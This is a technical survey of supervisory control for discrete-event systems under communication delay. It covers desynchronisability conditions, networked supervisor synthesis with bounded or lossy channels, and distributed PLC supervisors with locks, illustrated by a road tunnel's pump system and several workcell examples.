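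A synchronous closed loop is desynchronisable if it is branching bisimilar to the version with buffers. Two systems are branching bisimilar if their states can be paired, starting with the initial states, so that every visible step from a state has a matching step from its partner and the resulting states are also paired. The partner may take hidden steps first, as long as it stays paired with the same state throughout. This is stricter than comparing sequences of visible events, because it also accounts for hidden steps that remove an option, such as a step that leads to a deadlock.

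### Three case studies

Before there was a theorem, Beohar, Cuijpers and Baeten (2009), in *Design of asynchronous supervisors*, had tried all four schemes on small industrial examples: a pair of machines, a lift with a pusher, and a pneumatic cylinder. They computed each supervisor with Supremica, translated the automata by hand into a process algebra (a formal language for communicating systems), and used the tool mCRL2 to compare the versions with and without buffers.

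The lift deadlocked under all four schemes. Beohar and colleagues traced the deadlock to self-loops, transitions that leave the plant in the same state. Their printed model shows how this can happen. The lift rises only if its up signal is on and its down signal is off. Early in the cycle, the supervisor switches the down signal on, then switches the up signal on and the down signal off. If "down off" overtakes "down on", the lift accepts it without effect, because the signal is already off. When "down on" arrives, both signals end up on, and the supervisor waits forever for the lift to rise. Removing the self-loops eliminated the deadlock without changing the synchronous system.

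For the cylinder, the unbounded buffers produced infinitely many states, so Beohar and colleagues repeated the analysis with buffers that held one message each. Infinitely many states can arise when a supervisor can repeat a cycle of commands without waiting for any response, because messages can then accumulate in a buffer without limit.

The supervisor's record matched the synchronous system in more cases than any other scheme, partly by construction. The record is always a path through the supervisor's automaton, which has the same paths as the synchronous loop, so it can't contain an illegal sequence, whatever the plant does. Comparing sequences alone would therefore pass every such system, even one that deadlocks. Branching bisimulation is a stricter comparison that these systems can fail, so it is the informative one.

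The 2009 report ends with four conditions for which Beohar and colleagues had no finished proof. These conditions banned all self-loops and required every cycle to contain both a command and a plant event. The 2010 theorem drops both requirements.

### The conditions and the theorem

The synchronous loop must first be well posed, meaning that at the start and after every exchange, the supervisor can receive any event the plant can produce and the plant can accept any command the supervisor can send. A loop can run correctly under synchrony without being well posed. In an example from 2009, the plant can either produce *a*, wait for a command and start again, or produce *b* and stop. The supervisor has no transition for *b*, so *b* never occurs under synchronous composition. With a buffer, the plant can produce *b*, and the system then gets stuck. Beohar and Cuijpers conjecture that supervisory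 control theory always produces well-posed loops, which is plausible because a proper supervisor never blocks an uncontrollable event.

The reordering condition deals with messages that overtake each other. If the synchronous loop can execute a series of commands ending in c, and the plant on its own could accept c immediately, then the loop must also permit c immediately. The same must hold for a series of plant events and what the supervisor could receive. The lift with self-loops violates this condition because it can accept "down off" when the loop permits only "down on".

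Finally, the loop must have the diamond property. If two different events a and b are both possible in some state, each must remain possible after the other, and "a, b" must lead to the same state as "b, a". Both orders therefore have the same continuations, which the one-line version of delay insensitivity does not guarantee.

By the theorem, a deterministic synchronous loop that satisfies these conditions is branching bisimilar to its buffered version for any buffer sizes m, n > 0. The comparison uses the supervisor's record. The designer can therefore keep the supervisor without knowing how long messages take or how many can be waiting.

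Beohar and Cuijpers prove the theorem by explicitly pairing a state of the synchronous loop with states of the buffered system that contain the same supervisor state. The plant's state may differ only because of messages in the bags. The buffered plant is ahead of the synchronous one by the events whose reports are still waiting, and behind it by the commands it has not yet received. A lemma extends the diamond property from single events to sequences, so the order in which these messages arrive does not affect the state the system reaches.

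The proof then covers six cases: a visible step of the synchronous loop, a visible step of the buffered system and a hidden step, each for commands and for plant events. In every case, the step leads to another pair. The reordering condition is needed when a message leaves a bag before one that was sent earlier. None of the cases depends on the number of waiting messages, so the result holds for every buffer size. The proof also shows that hidden steps are inert, meaning they never change what the supervisor can do or observe later.

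### What the supervisor's record leaves out

A safety requirement concerns what the plant does, but the theorem compares what the supervisor sends and receives. Neither paper examines this difference, so the checks below go beyond them.

The release example is well posed. In Open, the supervisor can receive a freeze and the server can accept a release. In Released, the supervisor can still receive freezes, and in Frozen neither side sends anything. The reordering condition also holds, because there is only one kind of command and one kind of event. But the theorem does not apply, because the diamond property fails in Open, where a freeze and a release are both possible but the loop permits no release after a freeze.

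With bags, the violation described earlier is possible because the supervisor can send a release while the report of a freeze is still in the event bag. The plant then moves to Violated, and the supervisor's record is "release, freeze" while the plant's is "freeze, release".

Branching bisimulation detects this in the four-state model, but only for an incidental reason. In the synchronous loop, the supervisor can receive any number of freezes after a release, whereas a plant in Violated produces no more of them. If at most one freeze can ever occur, the supervisor has the same choices with and without buffers. Before it has sent or received anything, it can send a release or receive a freeze. After sending a release, it can still receive one freeze, whether the freeze came before or after the release in the plant. After that, nothing more happens. Pairing all states that contain the same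 supervisor state gives a branching bisimulation, so this version of the example is desynchronisable for every buffer size, even though the server can carry out a release after a freeze.

Desynchronisability is defined through the supervisor's record, so it does not imply safety. It guarantees that every message the supervisor receives is consistent with the synchronous model, but a safety violation may leave no trace in those messages.

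### One part too many

The same gap appears in the two machines that Beohar and colleagues studied. Machine 1 puts its finished part into a storage place between the machines, and machine 2 takes it from there. The supervisor keeps machine 1 from starting another part while the place is full. When the first part is in storage, the supervisor sends "load 2". In the synchronous model this empties the place at once, so the supervisor may immediately send "load 1".

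If "load 2" and the later "load 1" are both in the bag, "load 1" can arrive first. Machine 1 then starts and finishes a second part while the first is still in storage. The supervisor records "load 1, unload 1, load 2, load 1, unload 1", which is legal. But the sequence at the plant is "load 1, unload 1, load 1, unload 1", which puts two parts in storage that holds only one.

Beohar and colleagues report that this example was equivalent to the synchronous system under all four schemes, including the plant's record. The run above contradicts that result for the model printed in their appendix, where each kind of message has its own buffer and "load 1" can overtake "load 2". Beohar and Cuijpers also say that this example and the lift satisfy their conditions. The printed models satisfy the diamond property but not the reordering condition. When the storage place is full, the loop can execute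 "load 2, load 1". Machine 1 could accept "load 1" immediately, but the loop does not yet permit it. In the lift, even without self-loops, "up on" can overtake "down on" in the same way. Beohar and Cuijpers may have checked the conditions on different versions of the models.

After removing the self-loops from the lift example, Beohar and colleagues found that the supervisor's record was branching bisimilar to the synchronous system, but the plant's record did not even contain the same sequences. A buffered system can always imitate the synchronous one by delivering each message at once, so the plant must have executed extra sequences, which the synchronous proof does not cover.

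### What the conditions protect

The conditions imply more than the equivalence that Beohar and Cuijpers use them to prove, and they protect the plant. One can show this by proving, by induction over the steps of the buffered system, that the plant's record and the supervisor's record are each always a history of the synchronous loop, and that delivering all waiting messages would bring both sides to a common state of that loop.

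The claim is true at the start, when the bags are empty. If the plant produces an event, the loop could have executed it after the plant's record so far, because the loop is well posed. If the plant takes a command from the bag, the reordering condition ensures that the loop permits the command at that point, even if the command has overtaken others. The same two arguments, with the roles exchanged, cover the supervisor's sends and receipts. After each step, the diamond property ensures that the remaining messages still lead both sides to a common state.

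The plant therefore never executes a sequence that the synchronous closed loop could not. The synchronous proof shows that all of that loop's sequences are legal, so safety carries over to the buffered system. The two records may list events in different orders, but both orders are legal and lead to the same state. The nonblocking property also carries over. From any point, the two sides can receive all waiting messages, after which the synchronous proof guarantees that they can complete the task.

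A designer who wants to keep a synchronous supervisor should therefore check the three conditions directly, because a tool that only confirms equivalence of the supervisor's record would accept both the single-freeze example and the overfull storage place.

### Which systems qualify

Keeping the supervisor does not reduce speed or permissiveness, but few systems may satisfy the conditions. Beohar and Cuijpers expect reordering and the diamond property to be much harder to attain than well-posedness, and they leave open whether the conditions are reasonable for industrial applications. They did not analyse how much computation the checks need, but they expect it to be less than computing a new supervisor for bounded delay would need.

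The diamond property excludes every state with a real choice. Leal and colleagues' transfer line does not satisfy it, because of the choice between machines 2 and 4. Neither does an agent that chooses one of several mutually exclusive actions, or the pneumatic cylinder, where the plant can respond to one command with either of two events. Beohar and Cuijpers suspect that they can weaken the property for two commands that are possible in the same state. This seems right, because the supervisor makes that choice itself and does not need a message to learn the outcome.

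Beohar and Cuijpers acknowledge that the conditions are also not necessary. A release server that keeps its own record of freezes is safe with any delay, but it violates the diamond property. It carries out a release that arrives before a freeze and rejects one that arrives after it, so the two orders lead to different states. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than safety requires, since the order can affect the state without causing harm.

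Some systems need only a small change to satisfy all three conditions. In the example with two machines, machine 2 could report when it has taken the part from storage, and the supervisor could wait for this report before sending "load 1". The two commands can then never be in the bag together while the storage place is full, so the loop satisfies the conditions. However, machine 1 may have to wait for one message in each direction before it starts its next part. A similar report would not help in the release example, because the command there conflicts with a plant event, which the supervisor cannot hold back.

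## A remote supervisor on a network with bounded delay

If a synchronous supervisor does not tolerate delay, a designer can add the delay to the model and compute a new supervisor. Messages in transit then count as part of the plant's state, so the safety proof covers them. Unlike the conditions for message buffers, this method needs a known limit on the delay, but it also works on plants with real choices between events. The computation may show that no suitable supervisor exists. Rashidinejad and colleagues developed a version for delays measured in time, and they report that no earlier method had combined timed delays with proofs that the supervisor is both nonblocking and maximally permissive.

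### One event becomes three

Rashidinejad and colleagues use separate events for three steps that the synchronous theory merges: the supervisor sends a command (the enabling event), the plant executes the enabled event, and a report of it reaches the supervisor (the observation). An uncontrollable event has no enabling event, because the plant executes it spontaneously. Another event, *tick*, marks the passage of one unit of time. A command always takes N_c ticks to reach the plant, and a report always takes N_o ticks to reach the supervisor.

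The model represents the control channel as a list of commands, each with a counter for the ticks left until it arrives. The list preserves the order of the commands. The observation channel is an unordered collection of reports with similar counters, so reports that are due at the same time can arrive in any order.

The plant can execute a controllable event only if the command at the head of the list has arrived. Whenever the plant executes an event, controllable or not, a report with counter N_o enters the observation channel. Each tick lowers all counters by one, and no tick can occur while a report is due. A command that the plant has not used by the next tick disappears, so the plant cannot act on an old permission.

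The tick is the only event that the plant and supervisor still execute at the same instant. The method therefore assumes that they share a clock instead of assuming that they share every event.

### The networked plant

An example from Rashidinejad and colleagues shows why a supervisor has to act ahead of time. An event *a* is harmless after one tick but leads to a dead end after two. A synchronous supervisor permits *a* after the first tick. If the command takes one tick to arrive, the plant executes *a* after the second tick and gets stuck. The supervisor must therefore send the command before the first tick.

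The networked plant is an automaton that contains all these possibilities. Each state consists of a state of the plant, the contents of the two channels, and a state of a second copy of the plant that runs N_c ticks ahead. The second copy leaves out the uncontrollable events, which nobody can predict, and determines which commands the supervisor might usefully send now.

In the networked plant, the supervisor can disable only the enabling events. It observes the enabling events, the reports and the ticks, but not the plant's own events. It cannot stop the clock, but some events can be made to happen before the next tick, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. Rashidinejad and colleagues call these events forcible and assume that sending a command is one of them.

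Like the synchronous algorithm, this one removes states in rounds, but it starts from the whole networked plant. Each round removes states that cannot reach a finishing state, states from which no further tick can occur, and states from which the supervisor cannot prevent the system from reaching one of these. Each round also disables the commands that lead to the removed states.

The main difference is that the supervisor may be unable to tell some states apart. If a command is dangerous in one state, the algorithm also disables it in every state that produces the same observations.

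### The pedestrian and the bus

In Rashidinejad and colleagues' main example, a pedestrian must jump out of the way before a bus passes. If the bus passes first, the plant enters a state from which it cannot complete its task. Commands and reports take one tick each, and the channels have room for one command and two reports. Suppose that the pedestrian can jump from the first tick onwards and that the bus passes right after the second tick.

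Without delay, the supervisor can wait for the first tick and then make the pedestrian jump before the second. With delay, a command sent after the first tick arrives after the second, when the bus may already be passing. The supervisor must therefore send the command before the first tick. It receives the report of the jump only after the second tick, too late to correct anything.

The supervisor must also be able to send the command before the clock ticks. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that no networked supervisor exists for their example if commands are not forcible. With the times above, the first tick could then come before the command, and the command would arrive too late.

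Even this small example has many more states than its plant. The two reports and the command can each be absent, one tick away or due. This gives up to 27 message combinations for every pair of plant state and look-ahead state, though many never occur.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the supervisor never blocks an uncontrollable event and that the controlled system has four further properties.

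| Guarantee | Meaning | How the algorithm achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | the plant executes only histories that the requirement allows | it treats every violation as a dead end |
| Nonblocking | the system can complete its task from every state it can reach | it removes states that cannot reach a finishing state |
| Freedom from time-lock | another tick is possible from every state the system can reach | it removes states in which the clock stops for good |
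| Maximal permissiveness | the plant can do everything it could do under any other valid supervisor on the same network | it disables a command only if the command leads to a removed state, from the current state or from one that looks the same |

To guarantee safety, Rashidinejad and colleagues add a dead-end state to the requirement and direct every forbidden event there. The algorithm then avoids violations as part of avoiding blocking, using the supervisor's limited information. It can be unsafe to compute the largest controllable part of the requirement first, as in the synchronous theory, and then apply the networked method to the result. The first computation may rely on disabling an event in one state but not in another, even though a remote supervisor cannot tell the two states apart.

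All four guarantees assume a global clock, known and constant delays, no lost messages, and a supervisor that receives a report of every plant event. Two further assumptions ensure that the networked plant includes everything the original plant can do. At least N_c ticks must be possible before the first controllable event, so that its command has time to arrive, and the control channel must have room for every command in transit. If either assumption fails, the supervisor may be maximally permissive only for a model that omits part of the plant's behaviour.

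Maximal permissiveness also does not make a supervisor useful. In the release example, the best networked supervisor still never permits a release.

The clock does help if the plant gives advance notice. Suppose an announcement precedes every freeze by at least three ticks, and both delays are one tick. When the supervisor sends a permission, any announcement it has not yet received is at most one tick old, so the freeze is at least two ticks away. The permission arrives after one tick and expires at the next if the server has not used it, so any release comes before the freeze. In general, the notice must be longer than the two delays combined. If it only equals their sum, the freeze and the release can fall between the same two ticks, in either order.

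### Delay counted in events

Many other methods measure a delay by the number of events that the plant executes while a message is in transit. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes one such theory, which Feng Lin published in 2014. Suppose that commands can be up to M events late and that the plant keeps applying the last command it received. K, again the set of legal histories, is network controllable if, after any history in K, every event that the plant can execute is legal whenever it is uncontrollable or was legal at any point during the last M events. The release example fails this test even with M = 1, because after a freeze the plant can still execute a release, which was legal one event ago but no longer is.

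Network observability is the corresponding condition for late or lost reports. The same history may produce any of several delayed observations. For every legal next event, at least one of these observations must be enough to establish that the event is legal after every history that could have produced that observation. Feng Lin proved that a supervisor attaining exactly K exists if and only if K is both network controllable and network observable.

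The overview also gives a theorem by Seong-Jin Park and Kwang-Hyun Cho (2006) that includes the nonblocking property. Here K contains only histories that complete the task. The supervisor observes every event, both channels preserve order, and the plant executes a controllable event only with permission. While a permission is on its way, up to D uncontrollable events can occur. The theorem also assumes that the plant never produces more than D uncontrollable events in a row. A nonblocking supervisor that attains exactly K despite the delay then exists if and only if

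1. K is controllable,
2. K is delay-nonconflicting for the bound D, and
3. K contains every beginning of its histories at which the plant's task is already complete.

The second condition concerns the delay before a permission takes effect. After the supervisor chooses a permission, up to D further uncontrollable events may occur before the plant uses it. If the permission is legal when chosen but becomes illegal during these events, sending it risks a violation, while withholding it rules out a history that K is supposed to include. A delay-nonconflicting specification has no such conflicts. The condition resembles delay insensitivity, extended from a single uncontrollable event to a sequence.

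Checking the condition takes time proportional to the product of the number of plant states, the number of specification states, and the number of uncontrollable events raised to the power D. With ten uncontrollable events, the last factor is 1,000 for D = 3 and a million for D = 6. The assumption about D also excludes any plant with a sensor that can switch on and off repeatedly without a command. Zhu and colleagues note that if the specification fails the check, the theorem provides no way to find a smaller one that passes.

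Rashidinejad and colleagues object to counting delay in events because events take different amounts of time. A network's delay bound is given in milliseconds, so the designer has to work out how many events the plant can execute in that time. A burst of sensor signals can exceed a bound that was generous under normal operation. However, an event count needs no clock, and only events in the plant can make a command unsafe while it is in transit. The main disadvantage of counting events is that a supervisor without a clock cannot tell whether no event has occurred or a report is late. If it had a clock and the delay were constant, it could conclude from the lack of a report that no event occurred before a certain time.

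Variable delays also make it harder to prove nonblocking, the property that the system can always finish its task. The supervisor may observe the same plant history differently from one run to the next and so grant different permissions. A safety proof must therefore cover every history that is possible under some combination of delays. But a history that completes the task under one combination may be impossible under another, so finding one such history does not prove nonblocking.

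A supervisor can permit more if it keeps track of the commands it has sent. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays*, point out that most earlier methods estimated the plant's state as if it ran without control. Those estimates could include states that the supervisor had made unreachable, and guarding against such states makes a supervisor stricter than necessary. Hou and colleagues' method updates the estimate after each report using the earlier commands, including those still in transit. They use it to compute supervisors that are safe and maximally permissive.

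### Lost messages

The network can delay or lose the messages that carry information to the supervisor and permissions to the plant. *Networked Supervisor Synthesis Against Lossy Channels with Bounded Network Delays* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) models the channels as automata and joins them to the plant. In this model, each message either arrives within a bounded number of events or is lost. An existing synthesis tool can then compute a supervisor for the enlarged plant, so no new algorithm is necessary.

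This tool often finds no solution when messages can be lost. To keep the model finite, Lin and colleagues limit how many commands the supervisor can send after each report. If all of these commands are lost, the plant waits for a command while the supervisor waits for a report. The nonblocking requirement forbids this deadlock, and the tool may have to delete every state to avoid it.

Lin and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. First, at most m commands in a row can get lost, and the supervisor may send m + 1 after each report. Second, if a report can get lost, the plant must later produce another report that cannot get lost, without needing a new command. Any supervisor the tool finds without these assumptions is still correct, but the assumptions make it more likely that a supervisor exists. Both become unnecessary if the model includes ticks, because the supervisor can then resend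 a command after a certain time without a report.

They tested the method on a one-way track like Ramadge and Wonham's, but with two sections instead of four between stations A and B. Again, two trains must never share a section. One sensor reports each departure from A and another reports each arrival at B, but nothing reports when a train crosses between the sections. Reports can be one event late, and those from A can get lost, but those from B cannot. The resulting supervisor lets one train leave and holds the other until it receives the report that the first has arrived at B, so it does not need the report from A.

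A designer must also decide what the plant does when a command is missing. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' model, the plant does not execute a controllable event without a fresh command, so losing a command could stop the plant but could not leave an old permission in force. In Feng Lin's theory, the plant keeps applying the previous command, which can be dangerous if the lost command was meant to withdraw a permission. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025), the plant also repeats its previous input after a loss. The paper covers linear systems with random disturbances, such as a motor whose speed varies continuously. Repeating the input often makes sense for these systems because cutting it could be worse.

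Zheng, Shu and Lin (2026), in *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, model an attacker who can delete, insert or replace reports and alter commands. A deleted report has the same effect on the supervisor as a lost one. They show that a single best safe supervisor may not exist under these attacks, and give a method for computing a safe one that may not be the best. They refer readers to earlier surveys for ordinary delays and losses, so their results do not change the conclusions above.

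### What the larger model costs

The two trains have only 16 combinations of positions, but the plant with channels has 960 states and 3,072 transitions. The supervisor that Lin and colleagues computed has 75 states and 174 transitions, and a standard reduction cut it to 5 states and 25 transitions. Most of the computation is therefore in constructing the supervisor, and the finished supervisor can be small enough for simple hardware.

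Their general formula for the largest possible number of states gives 6,400 for the trains when reports can be up to one event late and commands are immediate. Each additional event of report delay multiplies this bound by five. If commands can also be one event late, the bound rises to about 3.9 million, even without losses. The actual number can be much lower, as it was in the example, but a model with dozens of events and longer delays could easily be too large to build.

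Measuring delay in ticks causes a similar problem, because a finer clock means more ticks for the same delay. If ticks in the pedestrian example were a tenth as long, each message could be absent or have any of eleven counter values, and the number of message combinations would rise from 27 to 1,728. Rashidinejad and colleagues acknowledge that large models are a problem and suggest timed automata, which represent time with clock variables instead of individual ticks.

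How much behaviour the supervisor must forbid because of delay depends on the plant. On the railway, delay makes the second train wait a little longer but removes none of the possible orders of events. Even with immediate reports, the supervisor would have to hold the second train until the first reached B, because it receives no report of the crossing between sections. In the release example, by contrast, delay rules out every release.

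The order in which messages arrive can also determine whether a supervisor exists. In another of Rashidinejad and colleagues' examples, commands for *a* and *b* arrive together, and the plant gets stuck if it executes *b* first. The supervisor only has to avoid sending *b* at the start if the control channel preserves order, but the algorithm finds no supervisor if *b* can overtake *a*.

### When a delay exceeds the bound

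None of these proofs covers a message that takes longer than the model allows. In the example with advance notice, suppose an announcement takes two ticks to reach the supervisor instead of one. The supervisor may then send a permission when the freeze is only one tick away, and the server may execute the release just after the freeze, which is a violation.

Zhu and colleagues note that the bound can also serve as a time-out, after which a message counts as lost. This works well for commands, because the supervisor can timestamp each one and the plant can reject any that arrives too late, as if it had been lost. It works less well for reports, because the reported event has already happened in the plant. The supervisor remains safe only if its model includes the possible loss of that report, and Rashidinejad and colleagues' model does not.

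Their model assumes a constant delay, so it also excludes messages that arrive early. A receiver can hold each early message until the full delay has passed, provided its clock agrees with the sender's. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that their method can be extended to bounded delays and lost messages by changing the networked plant, without changing the synthesis algorithm.

A designer could make violations of the delay bound rare by choosing a very large one, but this increases the number of states and can remove useful behaviour. With three ticks of notice before each freeze, a supervisor can permit releases if each delay is one tick. If the designer raises the bound for reports to two ticks, the two delays add up to the full three ticks of notice, and the supervisor can never permit a release.

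Alternatively, the plant can send regular signals, and the supervisor can stop issuing commands when one is overdue. This limits how long the supervisor acts on old information, but it cannot recall a permission already sent.

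## A road tunnel run by several supervisors that exchange messages

A supervisor for a large installation may not fit into the memory of one PLC. Engineers can then split it into local supervisors on separate controllers, each controlling its own part of the plant. A local supervisor reads its own sensors directly but depends on messages for events elsewhere, so splitting introduces delay even if every controller sits next to its machines. Each local supervisor also has its own record of events, so two of them can issue commands that are each legal according to the issuer's record but together break the requirement.

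One remedy is to make the controllers take turns in a common cycle, as Reijnen and colleagues did with the two parts of a safety PLC. Schouten, Moormann and colleagues (2021) expect this to become too slow as the number of controllers grows. In *Synthesis and Implementation of Distributed Supervisory Controllers with Communication Delays*, they let the controllers run independently, check which late messages can do harm, and add locks for those.

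### Splitting the supervisor

The case study is the system that collects rainwater in a traffic tunnel. It has three cellars, each with two pumps and five water-level sensors. A cellar's mode is Store, Empty or Off. In Empty, the pumps start at a low water level, whereas in Store they start when the water reaches the highest sensor. Each of the tunnel's two traffic tubes is in the state Operational, Emergency or Recovery. Under automatic control, a cellar may switch to Store while a tube is in Emergency or Recovery, and to Empty when both tubes are Operational.

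The model has 27 components and 37 requirements. Schouten and colleagues recorded in a matrix which components depend on each other through a requirement. They then used a clustering algorithm, with some adjustment by hand afterward, to divide the components into two groups with few dependencies between them. One group contains the middle cellar and the first main cellar, and the other contains the two tubes and the second main cellar.

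They then synthesised a global supervisor made up of 33 smaller supervisors arranged in a tree. Only one of the 33 involves both groups. They gave each controller the supervisors for its own group and a copy of the shared one, and removed from that copy every rule that disables the other group's commands. This step, called localisation, preserves the behaviour of the global supervisor as long as messages take no time.

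After the split, the first controller still needs the state of the tubes, because the modes of its cellars depend on that state. The second controller needs nothing from the first, so the only messages that could arrive late are reports about the tubes.

### Which late reports do harm

Suppose one tube is Operational and the other is in Recovery. The second controller switches the tube in Recovery to Operational, and before the report reaches the first controller, the first controller switches the middle cellar to Store. This violates the requirement, but the first controller's outdated record still permits it. As with the release and the freeze, a controller has sent a command before learning of the event that should have prevented it. The harm is smaller here because the cellar can switch to Empty once the report arrives.

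To find such cases, Schouten and colleagues give each communicated event r a second event r′ for the arrival of its report, and compare r′ with every other event in the combined model. Two events are independent if they have the diamond property that Beohar and Cuijpers required for message buffers, which means that neither event prevents the other and their order does not matter. Two events are mutually exclusive if they are never possible at the same time. If each r′ and every other event are either independent or mutually exclusive, the local supervisors are delay-robust, meaning that delayed messages leave their joint behaviour unchanged.

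The proof reorders the events in a history. Since the report could have arrived at any point after r, any events between r and r′ must be independent of r′. Moving r′ earlier, past each of these events, until it directly follows r therefore leaves the final state unchanged. Doing this for every report produces a history without delay, which the synchronous proof covers.

The check found 36 pairs of events that were neither independent nor mutually exclusive. One pair is the report that a tube is Operational and the command that switches the middle cellar to Store.

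### How a lock restores the order

For these pairs, Schouten and colleagues use mutual-exclusion locks, a standard way to keep two programs from using the same resource at once. Each lock has a single token, and a controller must hold the token while it issues any command the lock covers. They cover all 36 pairs with four locks by assigning sets of commands to each lock instead of single commands.

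In the example, the token normally stays with the second controller. To switch the middle cellar to Store, the first controller must request the token, wait for it, issue the command, and send the token back. Meanwhile, the second controller cannot switch a tube to Operational. If the second controller makes its switch first, it sends the report before it gives up the token. The first controller therefore receives the report before it can act and decides with an up-to-date record.

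This argument requires messages to arrive in the order the controllers send them. If the token arrived before the report, the first controller would hold the token but decide using old information.

A lock also works only if both events are controllable, because a controller cannot hold back an uncontrollable event until it has the token. Schouten and colleagues have no solution for pairs that include an uncontrollable event, though no such pair occurred in the pump system. The freeze in the release example is uncontrollable, so a lock between the supervisor and the release server would not have helped.

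### What the locks cost

Before each command covered by a lock, the first controller has to wait for its request to reach the second controller and for the token to come back. It may wait much longer, because the second controller can use the token repeatedly while a request is pending. A queue would prevent this, but Schouten and colleagues left one out to keep the supervisors small. They also had to set the order in which a controller acquires several tokens. Otherwise, each controller could hold one token and wait forever for the other's.

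The locks also make each controller dependent on the other. If the first controller fails while it holds a token, the second can never again issue the commands that the lock covers. These probably include a tube's switch to Emergency, since a late report of that switch conflicts with the command to empty a cellar. A fault in the pump controls could then block the switch. The model does not cover this case, because it assumes that every message arrives eventually. A time-out that creates a new token would let the second controller continue, but if the first was only slow, there would be two tokens, and both controllers could issue conflicting commands at the same time.

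The global supervisor has 54.4 billion states, while the local ones have 9.8 billion (18%) and 77.6 million (0.14%). Schouten and colleagues expect this reduction to save memory and shorten the controllers' cycles, but they did not measure response times. They also warn that the locks make the local supervisors considerably larger, which works against the purpose of splitting the supervisor.

They ran CIF's controller checks, which led them to revise the model of the water sensors and repeat the whole procedure. They then tested the result on two real PLCs, connected by industrial Ethernet, that controlled simulated cellars through a set of scenarios. Such a test can show that the code works on real controllers, but it covers only the message timings that occur in the scenarios, so the case for safety under delay depends on the proof.

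Moormann, Schouten and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to a complete road tunnel in an article with the same title. They introduced a delay-robustness check, and used a parameter study and a comparison of lock implementations to improve the controllers' speed.

### An exact test for each message

The pairwise check is conservative because two orders may lead to different states without harm, so some of the 36 pairs may not have needed a lock. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2012) had already developed an exact test in *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay*.

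They model the channel for each communicated event as an automaton with two states, empty and full. The event r fills the channel, and the arrival of its report, r′, empties it. Nothing limits how long the channel stays full. The local supervisors are delay-robust with respect to r if three conditions hold once one erases r′ from all histories:

1. The system with the channel has the same histories as the system without delay.
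2. It completes its task after the same histories.
3. After each history, it can still complete the task in every way that the system without delay could.

The third condition detects delays that remove an option without producing an illegal sequence. To test all three conditions, an algorithm merges states of the delayed system that offer the same options when r′ is hidden. The supervisors pass exactly when the merged automaton is deterministic and identical to the global supervisor except for state names. The running time grows at most as the fourth power of the number of states.

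Beohar and Cuijpers's comparison could miss violations because it used the supervisor's record. Zhang and colleagues place each event at the time it occurs in the plant and hide only the arrival of reports, so the supervisors fail the test if an illegal sequence occurs in the plant.

The example is a workcell in which a feeder puts parts into an input buffer, a robot moves them to a lathe's buffer, and the lathe processes them. If the lathe's buffer is full, the robot may put a part into a standby buffer instead. The global supervisor has 70 states and 153 transitions.

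When the robot takes a part from the input buffer to load the lathe's buffer, the report to the feeder can be arbitrarily late. Until it arrives, the feeder's supervisor counts one part too many in the input buffer, so at worst it holds the feeder back. Adding a channel for this report increases the model to 124 states and 302 transitions, but merging reduces it to the original 70 states and 153 transitions.

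By contrast, a late report that the lathe has emptied its buffer can cause a violation. Until the report arrives, the robot's supervisor records the buffer as full and permits the robot to use the standby buffer, which the requirement forbids at that point. Whether a report withdraws a permission, as this one does, or grants one, as the first does, is a useful guide to where delay threatens safety. It fits the tunnel, where the switch to Operational withdraws the permission to store water.

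The test also depends on where the report is sent. When the robot takes a part for the standby buffer, the report can reach the feeder late, but it must reach the lathe's supervisor immediately. In practice, "immediately" means fast compared with the process, so a designer could reserve the fastest connections for messages that must not be late.

A designer has to test all the delayed messages together rather than one at a time, even though each additional channel can double the number of states. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with two events, either of which can be reported late without harm. If both reports are late, they can arrive in an order that leads the receiving supervisor to permit an illegal command. Supervisors that tolerate delay in a whole set of messages also tolerate it in any part of that set.

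### Bounded delays and lost messages

The two-state channel holds only one message, so in the model an event cannot recur until the report of its last occurrence has arrived. A command can be delayed until then, but an uncontrollable event may recur sooner in the real plant, which would make the model wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore check separately whether a channel would ever block such an event. In the workcell, they find that a channel can block the feeder's delivery of a part. The supervisors still work if the report of each delivery reaches the robot before the next delivery.

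In *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays and Losses*, Hou and Li (2023) object that this restriction slows the system down. Their channels can hold several messages and deliver them in order, each within a known number of clock ticks. The designer also specifies which messages the network can lose. With these bounds, the method can determine whether any suitable set of local supervisors exists, instead of only testing a given set.

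The main condition is network joint observability. It requires that if a command must be disabled after one history and enabled after another, the supervisor that controls the command receives different observations in the two cases, whatever the delays and losses. This condition, a controllability condition and a condition on when the task counts as complete are together necessary and sufficient for the existence of local supervisors that achieve exactly the required behaviour.

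Hou and Li apply the conditions to two robots that move parts between machines A and B. Robot 1 moves each part to A and then to B, and robot 2 returns it to A and finally to the conveyor. If robot 1 puts a new part on A while the previous one is still on B, neither part can continue. Messages can be one tick late, and the report that robot 2 has put a finished part on the conveyor can get lost. Suitable supervisors still exist because robot 1's supervisor only needs the report that the part has left B. This report cannot get lost, and it always arrives before robot 1 has to fetch the next part.

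| | Zhang and colleagues | Schouten and colleagues | Hou and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method decides | whether given supervisors tolerate delay | the same, but it can reject supervisors that do | whether suitable supervisors exist |
| Delay | unlimited | finite, in order | limited number of ticks, in order |
| Lost messages | no | no | yes, for chosen events |
| Can an event recur before its report arrives? | no | no | yes |

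The generality of Hou and Li's model makes it large. It combines every state of the plant with every possible content of all the channels, and n supervisors can have n(n − 1) channels.

### What no algorithm can decide

If the delay has no bound, finding suitable supervisors can be impossible in principle. *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems With Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication* (Tripakis, 2004) compares two models of delay. Between the sending and arrival of a message, the plant can execute at most k events in one model and any number in the other. Tripakis shows that the control problems form an infinite hierarchy with strict containments, so lengthening the permitted delay can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

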